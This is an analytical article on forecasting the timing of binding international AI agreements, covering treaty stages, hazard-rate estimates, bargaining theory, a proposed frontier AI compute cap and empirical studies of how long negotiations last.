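# When Binding International AI Agreements Will Be Reached: Forecasts, Precedents and the Effect of Fast AI Progress

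## What counts as a binding agreement, and how its date can be forecast

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, and governs how they build, use or oversee AI systems. So far states have mostly chosen non-binding instruments. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes how hundreds of ethics principles with no legal force appeared from the mid-2010s on, followed by recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO and then declarations at AI safety summits. The first binding instruments came only in 2024. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties that would go much further, and some would cap the size of the AI models anyone may train.

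Analysts and prediction platforms now assign dates and probabilities to binding international AI agreements. Their numbers are hard to compare because forecasters define "agreement" and "reached" differently.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty usually starts as a proposal from a government, a scholar or a campaign group. Negotiations begin only when states formally adopt a negotiating mandate, which sets out what the talks are to produce and by when. A mandate only to discuss a subject can run for years without committing anyone to draft a treaty. During negotiations, states turn competing drafts into one text.

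Work on a treaty's text ends with adoption, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, defines as the formal act that establishes the text's form and content. An international conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums instead require consensus, so any participating state can block adoption.

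Signature comes next. For most large treaties it is not the final step, although news reports often treat it as one. A state that signs subject to ratification has confirmed the text and accepted a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it consents to the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. The delay is deliberate, since it gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires.

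A treaty begins to bind its parties on the date it enters into force. Multilateral treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications before that happens, and some also require that certain kinds of states be among those ratifying. A treaty on advanced AI could, for instance, require ratification by the countries where the leading developers work, and any one of those countries could then delay the treaty for all the others by not ratifying it.

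The time between these steps varies widely. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969 and had two agreements two and a half years later, in May 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. One of them, the Interim Agreement, capped both sides' long-range missile forces. The two countries signed it on 26 May 1972, the US Congress approved it on 30 September, and it entered into force on 3 October, just over four months after signing, according to the copy of its text in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America...*.

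In 1969, states concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for treaties. It entered into force on 27 January 1980. Someone asked in 1965 to forecast the year of the convention could have correctly answered either 1969 or 1980. A forecast of "a treaty by 2030" is similarly unclear unless the forecaster says whether 2030 is the year of the mandate, the adopted text, the signatures or the entry into force.

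A framework convention sets general duties first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols or annexes. For the ozone layer, states concluded the framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which contains the specific obligations, in 1987. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and specific duties from the outset on matters where states already converge. Anyone forecasting a framework convention on AI needs to say whether a framework without specific duties would count.

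### Binding agreements and political commitments

An agreement is binding if the parties intend it to create legal rights and duties, and its title matters little. The 1969 Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", and the United Nations guide gives examples of binding instruments called protocols, exchanges of notes and declarations. The 1984 Joint Declaration on the future of Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty between the United Kingdom and China. But the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in 2023, is a political commitment that creates no legal obligations for the governments that endorsed it.

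In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even an oral promise can bind a state if both sides intend it to. But leaders often state shared principles without meaning to create law, so a forecaster would want evidence of legal intent before counting this agreement as more than a political commitment.

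Political commitments can still carry moral and political weight, and governments can conclude them faster because they need no ratification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals, cites Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, who expect little more than non-binding agreements and declarations of principle in the short term, possibly as groundwork for binding ones. A forecaster who counts such declarations as "agreements" will therefore predict much earlier dates.

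The United States could join a binding AI agreement without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In US usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate have approved it, which is a narrower meaning than in international law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) cites an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without that vote. Congress approves some of them through ordinary legislation, while others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement through legislation, and the Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement.

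It is less certain that this route would be open for an agreement on advanced AI. The United States has traditionally concluded arms control agreements as treaties. A 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or further legislation, and the Senate has declared more than once that it would consider such limits only under the two-thirds procedure. The notable exception is the SALT I Interim Agreement, which Congress approved by legislation as a five-year stopgap while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement. No court has specified which agreements must go to the Senate. The State Department weighs several factors when choosing an agreement's form, including the need to conclude it quickly. The Senate's two-thirds rule is therefore a reason to expect delay, but a weaker one than it first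 appears.

### Three agreements that forecasts confuse

A forecaster who has specified the stage and legal form still has to decide what the agreement is about. Published forecasts often conflate three quite different subjects.

The least demanding definition counts any binding treaty that deals with AI. If signature is enough, this has already happened, because the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force, so entry into force can still be forecast.

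A treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate conduct in war, and it could be strict and widely ratified without affecting the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, and states have discussed them for years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The most demanding target is an agreement that includes the United States and China and limits or monitors the development of frontier AI. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would do this with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Several proposals add a second, higher threshold,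 above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Scholefield and colleagues propose mandatory audits above a threshold, under a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development.

All these texts come from researchers and campaigners, so they are still proposals. The US and Chinese governments also seem to hold quite different public positions, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

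Evidence about one of these targets is of limited use in forecasting the others. The 2024 convention shows that states can conclude a treaty on AI, but it is much weaker evidence that two rivals will accept limits on a technology in which they are competing. A usable forecast question would be, for example, whether the United States and China will both have signed a binding agreement by the end of 2035 that limits or monitors AI training above a stated compute threshold. The date and threshold are debatable, but everyone answering the question would be forecasting the same event.

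### Base rates and unfinished negotiations

Once the question is fixed, forecasters usually choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. They then work out its base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, the event happened in that set. Both steps involve judgment. Arms control agreements between two rivals and environmental treaties with many parties are both plausible reference classes for a frontier AI agreement, and they may well give different answers. The starting date matters too. A negotiation looks shorter when measured from its mandate than from the first proposal, and a set that contains only cases with a mandate leaves out every proposal that never got one.

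Some cases are also still unfinished when the data are collected, a problem statisticians call censoring. In 1986 states concluded a second Vienna Convention, on treaties to which international organisations are parties, and it had still not entered into force when the United Nations issued its guide in 1999. A researcher collecting data that year would have known only that the wait was longer than about thirteen years. Leaving such cases out makes treaties look faster than they are, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

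The standard remedy is to estimate a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The simplest estimate divides the number of events by the total years of waiting, including the years from unfinished cases. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the expected wait is 1/*h* years, and the chance of the event within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*).

An example with invented numbers shows how much pending proposals can matter. Six of ten proposals become treaties after three years each, and the other four are still pending after ten years. Someone who counts only the finished treaties gets a mean of three years and may predict the next treaty in about that time. Counting the pending proposals as if they had finished in year ten raises the mean to 5.8 years, which is still too low because none of them has finished. The hazard calculation divides the six treaties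 by the total years of waiting, which are 6 × 3 = 18 for the successes plus 4 × 10 = 40 for the pending proposals, or 58. This gives a hazard of about 10% a year and an expected wait of nearly 10 years, more than three times the three-year mean. At that rate, the chance of a treaty is about 40% within five years and about 64% within ten.

Even this estimate leans on the assumption that the hazard is constant, and the same invented data give some reason to doubt it:

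| Period after the proposal | Years of waiting | Treaties | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to year 3 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Year 3 to year 10 | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole period | 58 | 6 | about 10% |

If the true hazard were 10% a year throughout, the probability of 28 years of waiting without a single treaty would be only about 6%. Perhaps proposals lose momentum with age, or perhaps the ten proposals differed from the start and the easy ones became treaties early. Either way, a proposal that has already waited ten years has worse prospects than the average suggests. Some proposals may never become treaties, in which case an "expected wait" is the wrong figure to quote and the probability of a treaty by a given date is safer. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only six events. A conventional 95% interval for the hazard runs from roughly 4% to 22% a year, which corresponds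 to an expected wait of between about four and a half and 26 years.

In terms of hazard rates, fast AI progress or a campaign would bring a treaty nearer if it raised the yearly chance of one above what it would otherwise have been. In the invented example, doubling the hazard rate would cut the expected wait from nearly ten years to nearly five and raise the chance of a treaty within five years from about 40% to about 64%.

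## Bargaining theory: why states settle quickly or slowly

Bargaining theory offers an explanation for why the yearly chance of an agreement is high in some negotiations and low in others. In the 1980s most theorists of international cooperation focused on cheating. They argued that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can later punish the other for breaking its word. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon accepted that this expectation makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argued that it can also make the agreement slower to reach.

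### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two possible agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose something every year they go without an agreement. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The second phase begins when one side concedes. The states carry out the agreement, but each has a short-run reason to cheat while the other complies.

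How much a state gains by winning the first phase depends on how long the second will last. Suppose better terms are worth 1 a year to a state that discounts future gains at 5% a year. They are worth about 4.4 under a five-year agreement and 1/0.05 = 20 under a permanent one. The state would therefore accept more than four times as much loss from delay to win them permanently. Its rival has the same incentive, so both hold out longer.

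The model also gives the length of the wait. In equilibrium neither state can do better by planning to concede earlier or later, and the chance that one of them concedes stays the same from year to year. This is the constant hazard rate that simple forecasts assume. If each of the two possible agreements gives one side the whole yearly gain of 1, the hazard rate is

*h* = *r*(*c*₁ + *c*₂),

where *r* is the discount rate and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly losses from having no agreement. In Fearon's own example each state loses 5 a year and discounts at 10%, so the hazard rate is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The expected wait, 1/*h*, is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is 63%. If the states care more about the future and discount at only 5%, the expected wait doubles to two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%. These figures describe the slowest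 equilibrium, and the model has others in which one side may give in at once.

States settle faster on agreements that expire sooner. If they discount at 5% but sign for only five years, and bargain afresh each time the agreement expires, the same reasoning gives an expected wait of a little over five months instead of two years. They would face a similar wait at every renewal, though. The shorter wait also depends on each renewal reopening the terms. If the states expect the first agreement's terms to carry over, they are in effect bargaining over a permanent agreement from the start.

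In the basic model, each state knows what delay costs the other. Fearon also worked out a version in which the states do not know this. In that version, a state with low costs of delay holds out longer, partly to prove that its costs are low. The expected wait still grows as the states put more weight on the future.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Fearon notes that border disputes, whose settlements should last indefinitely, often continue for decades, while central banks quickly agree on joint action to steady a currency. But borders differ from currency operations in many ways besides duration, and he offers the comparison only as a preliminary check. In data on past negotiations, agreements without an end date also took about twice as long to negotiate as those with one. The model itself is limited because it allows only two possible agreements, whereas real negotiators can usually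 compromise between them. When theorists allow any compromise, the parties settle at once in some models but still have long standoffs in others.

### How many states must agree

Most treaty talks involve more than two states. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) studied how the number of parties and the voting rule affect delay. In their model, several players divide a fixed gain over a series of sessions. Before each session, every player can commit to a minimum share, as a government does when it promises voters it will accept nothing less. Each commitment has some probability of lapsing, perhaps because new information gives the government an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote.

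Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone demands so much that agreement requires all the commitments, or all but one, to lapse in the same session. Immediate agreement is also possible, but only if commitments are reliable enough. If they lapse often, each player is tempted to ask for more and gamble that the others will have to back down. With *n* players, commitments must hold with probability at least ((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))^(1/(*n* − 1)). The table gives this threshold for three group sizes, and the expected number of sessions in the slowest equilibrium if commitments hold half the time.

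| States that must all agree | Reliability of commitments needed for immediate agreement | Expected sessions in the slowest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2 |
| 5 | 82% | about 5 |
| 10 | 92% | about 93 |

The last figure shows how steeply delay can grow with the number of vetoes. It isn't a forecast, since real negotiators would change the procedure long before the ninety-third session. In the model, delay disappears once an agreement can pass with one player against it. The others can then leave out whichever player demands the most, so the players undercut one another's demands.

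That remedy would do little for the most demanding kind of AI agreement, one that limits frontier development in both the United States and China. Such an agreement needs both countries, and a majority rule, or a small group that goes ahead without the rest, puts pressure only on states whose participation is optional. Fearon cites an example from European integration, when France and Germany let Britain know that they might form a free trade area without it. Even if other states could no longer hold up an AI agreement, the United States and China would still face the two-sided contest over terms.

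Long gaps between sessions can add to the delay. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020) concluded in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an earlier version of their work, that unanimity is most harmful when there are many parties and long intervals between meetings. UN climate conferences, for instance, take place once a year. When sessions are close together, a commitment has less time to lapse before the next one, so gambling that a rival will back down is less attractive. Immediate agreement then becomes possible for a group of any size, but it isn't guaranteed, because slow equilibria also exist. Miettinen and Vanberg caution that this result depends on governments being able to renew their public commitments before every session, however soon it comes.

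A computer simulation suggests that impatience also strongly affects how long talks last. In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge simulated negotiators who joined nearby coalitions until each belonged to a group large enough to block a decision, or until one group had a winning majority. He ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of settings, with between 6 and 30 member states. Talks ended much sooner when negotiators were more impatient, and the length of talks rose almost in proportion to the number of states. Splitting the negotiators into two opposed camps made no difference to how long talks lasted.

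The last result does not apply to rivals such as the United States and China. Häge assumes that once everyone is in a blocking coalition, the coalitions compromise without delay, however far apart they are. His simulation therefore leaves out the stage at which two opposed camps would probably get stuck. It also covers only majority voting and talks in which everyone stands to gain.

### What fast AI progress changes

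Fast AI progress affects several parts of these models at once, and some of the effects bring agreement sooner while others delay it. If AI systems become dangerous sooner, each year without an agreement does more harm, which gives states a reason to settle earlier. In the example with a 5% discount rate, raising each state's yearly loss from 5 to 10 cuts the expected wait from two years to one. Some past treaties followed soon after a crisis.

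However, the terms of the agreement may become more valuable at the same time. A compute threshold that favours one country's companies matters more when AI is transforming the economy than when it is a minor industry. If the harm from delay and the value of better terms both double, the wait in Fearon's model does not change. Urgency therefore speeds agreement only when the harm governments expect from delay grows faster than the value they place on better terms. A danger that threatens both countries equally, such as a loss of control over AI systems, is more likely to meet this condition than commercial or military competition.

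AI progress could also work as a deadline. Fearon describes how the decisive concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came only in 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, American and European negotiators let similar dates pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. AI progress provides no comparable date. Even if both governments believe time for a useful agreement is running out, they may disagree by years about when it ends, and the one that expects more time has less reason to concede.

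A state that expects to pull ahead has a reason to delay an agreement. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued in a memo quoted by Fearon that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely. He wrote that American military potential was a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly, but he expected it to wear down the Soviet Union first.

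This motive to wait is stronger when the agreement will last longer. Suppose the yearly gain at stake is 1, and a state loses 5 for each year without an agreement, discounts at 5%, and expects better terms if it waits a year. Under a permanent agreement, waiting is worthwhile if the better terms are worth at least about 0.26 more a year. Under a five-year agreement, the state could sign now and renegotiate from its stronger position when the agreement expires, so waiting would give it better terms for only four years. Those terms would have to be worth about 1.4 more a year, which exceeds the entire yearly gain, so the state would do better to sign now.

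Both sides can have this motive at once if each thinks it will win the race. Miettinen and Vanberg cite a result by S. Nageeb Ali that lasting optimism can delay agreement when several parties must agree unanimously, but not when there are only two. The two-party result offers limited reassurance about US-China talks because it concerns a simpler game. The leading state's beliefs about danger probably matter more. Waiting is attractive if its government thinks racing ahead mostly brings rewards, but less so if it thinks the race could end in disaster for the leader too, because a bigger lead is then worth less.

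Fast progress also makes promises harder to believe. In Fearon's enforcement phase, a state compares what it gains from the agreement with what it could gain by cheating until the other side notices and responds. Suppose the state receives half the yearly gain of 1 under the agreement and would lose 5 a year once cooperation broke down. If secret cheating brings in 50 a year, the state still prefers to comply if the other side would detect the violation and respond within about 25 months. If AI progress doubles the reward for cheating to 100 a year, the limit falls to about 13 months. This calculation is generous because it assumes that retaliation still hurts when it comes, and a state that has used those months to gain a lasting lead may have little to fear from it.

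Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain over it seriously. Fearon expects them to sign vague statements, discuss verification or refuse to negotiate, and he partly interprets American arms control policy in the 1950s this way. Serious talks followed when monitoring became practical. Each side could tell whether the other had tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, which helped make the 1963 test ban possible, and satellites later let both count missiles without inspectors. For AI, faster progress favours a binding agreement only if methods for detecting violations improve as quickly as the rewards for cheating grow. Otherwise, more urgency could produce only more non-binding political commitments.

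Finally, states might reasonably wait in order to learn more. If nobody yet knows which AI systems are dangerous, rules fixed today may limit the wrong things. Miettinen and Vanberg mention models by Antonio Merlo and Charles Wilson in which the total gain from an agreement changes over time, so that some delay is efficient. The argument for waiting is strongest for rules that are hard to amend, and weaker if waiting could cause irreversible harm. It also applies more to the detailed rules than to the decision to have an agreement at all. States could set a provisional limit now and decide the conditions for changing it when they know more.

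### Time limits and the right to leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) takes this approach to an agreement between the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising or lifting the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the member states could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

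Finke borrows the 1985 ozone convention's idea of postponing a decision. But because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

He compares his proposal with arms control, especially the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear forces. He considers START perhaps the closest precedent. The table compares his proposal with START and two other agreements he reviews.

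| Agreement | Term | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's proposal for frontier AI | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 years | 3 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | 2 years |

The proposed term is a third as long as START's. Under Fearon's model, that should make the agreement quicker to reach, because each side would give up less by conceding a point. The notice period is also shorter than START's, but it is not unusual. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements analysed by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

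He chose four months based on a scenario in which a state that never joined obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the cap by then to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would drop the withdrawal clause. He points to the trouble such clauses have caused elsewhere. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still do not accept that it has left.

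Easy exit can weaken an agreement even if nobody uses it. Finke notes that AI developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race, and that the expiry date would give lobbyists an obvious target. Letting the cap lapse by default also favours whichever state wants the limits gone. Since an extension needs the members' consent, that state only has to refuse, and the others may have to offer it concessions. The war of attrition would begin again in year five. Finke suggests a variation in which a designated subset of members could approve the next phase. This would prevent minor holdouts from blocking an extension, but the subset would surely have to include the United States and China.

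A government that changed its mind about AI and had no lawful way to leave an agreement might cheat instead. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's AI infrastructure, so the main deterrent to breaking the agreement would be the damage to a state's reputation. Open withdrawal is less harmful than secret cheating because it warns the other members. Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not rule out withdrawal entirely, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still allows it in some circumstances, including certain fundamental and unforeseen changes.

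The length of notice involves a trade-off that is not explicit in Finke's scenario. Short notice helps members respond to an outsider but gives them less time to respond to a member that leaves. Four months might be enough if the remaining members still had large data centres running existing models and could turn them back to training. It would be too short if the departing state had spent the previous years stockpiling chips and refining its methods within the rules. If the "extraordinary events" clause is worded so loosely that a state can invoke it whenever the agreement becomes inconvenient, the agreement is in practice a four-month commitment that either side can renew or abandon. Governments could probably reach such an agreement sooner, but it would do much less to restrain a state that was about to pull ahead.

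## Statistical studies of how long negotiations last

Researchers have timed several hundred negotiations, most of them about trade, and found fairly short averages. Multilateral agreements since 1945 took a mean of 2.9 years to negotiate, a figure that Oliver Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023) drew from the political scientist Nicole Simonelli's data. Regional trade agreements took about 28 months. Both averages cover only negotiations that ended in an agreement, so they don't measure how often negotiations succeed.

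### Who proposes the agreement, and how long it lasts

Until the mid-2000s, scholars knew little about what happens during treaty talks because nobody had gathered data on many of them. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements from several fields, which records how long the talks for each agreement lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

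Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test several explanations for slow talks. She measured each negotiation from the first written proposal to signature. Her main finding is that when an intergovernmental organisation, such as a UN body, made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer and talks on other subjects took less time.

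A cap on AI training between military rivals looks like a security agreement, but common rules for testing commercial models may not. The finding is also only a correlation. Organisations may take up security problems that states have already failed to settle among themselves, in which case the difficulty of the problem would explain the long talks better than who proposed the agreement. Guest's mean for security agreements first proposed by a great power is 3.2 years, only about four months more than for multilateral agreements in general.

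Simonelli also tested the number of parties and the involvement of non-governmental organisations, but her summary of the results does not report a separate effect for either. The literature review in *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) cites her as showing that non-governmental organisations affect the length of talks, but does not say whether they shorten or lengthen them. Her work is therefore weak evidence that campaign groups speed up treaties. Trade data show the effect of the number of parties more clearly.

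How long an agreement is meant to last seems to strongly affect how long it takes to negotiate. Bearce and colleagues (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, used a random sample of agreements from different fields to compare open-ended agreements with those that had an end date or were short-term for some other reason. The open-ended agreements took twice as long to negotiate, which fits Fearon's model.

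However, negotiators choose whether to include an end date, so it is hard to tell how much the end date itself shortens talks. Governments in a hurry may add one to get past a disagreement, and routine agreements may be both quick to negotiate and likely to have an end date. A five-year limit on an AI agreement would probably shorten the talks, but the evidence does not show that it would halve their length.

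### What lengthens trade negotiations

Trade agreements are numerous and well documented, so researchers have been able to study them in more detail. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), analysed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for data on waiting times. The model splits a negotiation's hazard rate into two parts:

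*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

The first part, *h*₀(*t*), is a baseline that all the negotiations share. It depends only on how long the talks have lasted and can rise or fall in any pattern, so the researcher does not have to assume a constant hazard. The second part is a multiplier for each negotiation, based on features *x* such as the number of countries. To estimate the weights β, the method compares the features of each negotiation that concluded with those of all the talks still going after the same number of days. If the ones that conclude tend to involve fewer countries, the weight on the number of countries is negative.

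Moser and Rose found four features that mattered. Their coefficients imply the following changes in the chance that ongoing talks conclude in a given month.

| Difference between negotiations | Change in the monthly chance of a deal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many countries | −36% | −46% to −24% |
| Countries from more than one region | −50% | −67% to −23% |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | +50% | +8% to +108% |
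| Twice the income per head | +19% | +1% to +39% |

Population, the income gap between the partners and the amount they already exported to one another made no measurable difference to how long talks lasted. US involvement had no clear effect either, since the estimate points towards faster talks but is too imprecise to rule out slower ones.

Adding countries prolongs talks much less than in the worst case of Miettinen and Vanberg's model of unanimous bargaining. If the chance of concluding ongoing talks stayed constant over time, Moser and Rose's estimate would imply that trade talks among ten countries take only a little more than twice as long as talks among three. But groups in that worst case might never sign anything, and they would then be missing from a sample of signed agreements.

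In a version of the model that distinguishes only between bilateral and multilateral talks, bilateral talks concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of multilateral ones. A US-China agreement would be bilateral, but it would also cross regions, which slows talks. On the same estimates, the two effects together give about 1.7 times the rate of multilateral talks within one region. This figure applies only if rivals negotiating limits on a military and commercial technology behave like trading partners, which is a strong assumption.

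The content of an agreement also affects how long it takes to negotiate. In *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, Mölders found that agreements with more far-reaching provisions took longer to negotiate and ratify, and that domestic political constraints lengthened the talks. Lechner and Wüthrich compared 198 trade agreements with what each country had accepted in earlier ones. In their 2016 draft, democracies concluded agreements faster than autocracies, but became reluctant once an agreement required new commitments on about 19% of the provisions examined. In the published version, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of provisions that went beyond earlier commitments added about nine months to negotiations among democracies, but had no significant effect for other groups.

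Nearly every provision of a frontier AI agreement would go beyond what governments have accepted before, which suggests slow talks. But the estimate can't be used to predict how many years they would take, because it is based on trade agreements that mostly built on earlier ones, and a group including China would not count as democratic in that analysis.

These results can also change with the researcher's choices. In the draft, the distance between countries' starting positions affected whether they began talks but not how long the talks lasted. In the published version, which used the same number of negotiations but a revised analysis, it affected both. The published version also found that talks were shorter for agreements with escape clauses, which let a member suspend some obligations under pressure. Talks were longer when the conditions for using those clauses were strict. Together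 with the result on end dates, this makes it more plausible that governments settle faster when they know they can get out of their commitments.

### When the clock starts and stops

An average of "about three years" depends on which events the researcher chose as the start and finish. Moser and Rose searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal, which was often weeks or months before the signing ceremony. Their figure of 28 months would be longer if they had counted to the signing, as Simonelli does. She also starts counting earlier if somebody circulates a written proposal before governments agree to negotiate.

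Sources differ on how long even well-known talks lasted. Moser and Rose's paper lists the Dillon Round, world trade talks held in the early 1960s, at 22 months, but a table from another source, which they used in a short summary of the same research, lists it at 10. The tables also differ by five months on the Kennedy Round that followed. Both give 74 months for the Tokyo Round and 91 for the Uruguay Round, the last two completed, and both show the talks generally growing longer as more countries joined.

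The starting date would be even harder to determine for AI. Researchers and campaigners have already published draft treaties on frontier AI. If one of those counts as the first written proposal, the measured period has already begun, but if only a formal proposal from a government counts, it may not have. A forecaster who applies the 2.9-year mean has to choose a starting point first, and that choice could easily move the predicted date by several years.

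The averages of 2.9 years and 28 months also leave out the wait between signature and entry into force. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a compilation by a group that works on intellectual property, gives a mean of 3.4 years from agreement to entry into force for 21 treaties on other subjects. The median is 1.9 years, so a few slow treaties raise the mean. Adding 3.4 years to Simonelli's mean gives a little over six years from first proposal to binding force. That sum is rough because the two figures come from different sets of treaties.

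### Fewer new treaties since 2000

Gilligan and Simonelli presented their database in 2006, so it mostly reflects a period when states concluded more treaties than they do now. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counts new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, excluding amendments and protocols to existing ones.

| Decade | New multilateral treaties |
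|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 |
| 1960s | 35 |
| 1970s | 36 |
| 1980s | 34 |
| 1990s | 37 |
| 2000s | 20 |

The count includes no new treaties for 2011, 2012 or 2013. If treaties had kept arriving at random at the earlier average rate, the probability of 20 or fewer in a decade would have been below 1%. National records also show the decline. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* reports that the United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the 2000s, and Pauwelyn and colleagues report a fall from 206 to 90 for France.

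The rate of new treaties did not recover in the following decade. In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021) put the average since 2000 at fewer than two a year. He compared this with at least 34 in every earlier year, but 34 is the lowest total for a decade in Pauwelyn and colleagues' count. The rate therefore fell from about three and a half treaties a year to two or fewer.

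The implications for AI depend on what caused the shift away from multilateral treaties. Israel (2014), in *Treaty Stasis*, argued that a move to bilateral and non-binding arrangements can be a normal result of success, since a field with a working legal framework may need few new treaties. Pauwelyn and colleagues likewise considered this saturation part of the explanation, along with governments' growing preference for informal cooperation. Saturation should hardly affect AI, which has almost no treaties yet. The preference for informal cooperation is more relevant, because most international commitments on AI so far have been informal.

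Kravik's explanation is less encouraging. He found that states still regularly attempt new treaties, and he thinks the failures come mainly from the great powers being unable to agree on binding rules. In 2011, for example, states asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to propose ways to strengthen the law on detention in civil wars. The United States, Russia and India were among those that opposed new binding rules. By the end of 2015 states had limited the effort to non-binding results, and three years later they abandoned it without agreeing on even a non-binding result.

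The law of the sea has largely escaped the decline. Kravik attributes this to wide acceptance of its basic rules, a fairly even division of rights and duties, and negotiating forums that do not depend on consensus alone. States adopted an agreement on marine life in the high seas in June 2023, and it is set to enter into force on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the voting rules, but they would have no comparable body of accepted law to build on, and the leading AI developers are concentrated in a few countries.

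The factors that affect treaty-making can also change over time. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, studied the ratification of 350 treaties since 1945. States with left-wing leaders ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders during the Cold War, but the difference became negligible afterwards. The study covers ratification rather than negotiation, but a single average for the length of negotiations since 1945 could hide similar changes.

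Counts of new treaties do not measure how long talks now take. The number can fall because states begin fewer negotiations or because more negotiations fail, even if the successful ones are as quick as before. The 2.9-year mean may therefore still be roughly right for talks that succeed, even if success has become less common.

### The negotiations missing from the data

A sample of signed agreements leaves out every negotiation that failed or is still going on. It would omit the talks on a global plastics treaty, for example, which broke down for a second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* (2025). This omission, called survivorship bias, makes treaties look quicker to negotiate and more likely to be reached than they are.

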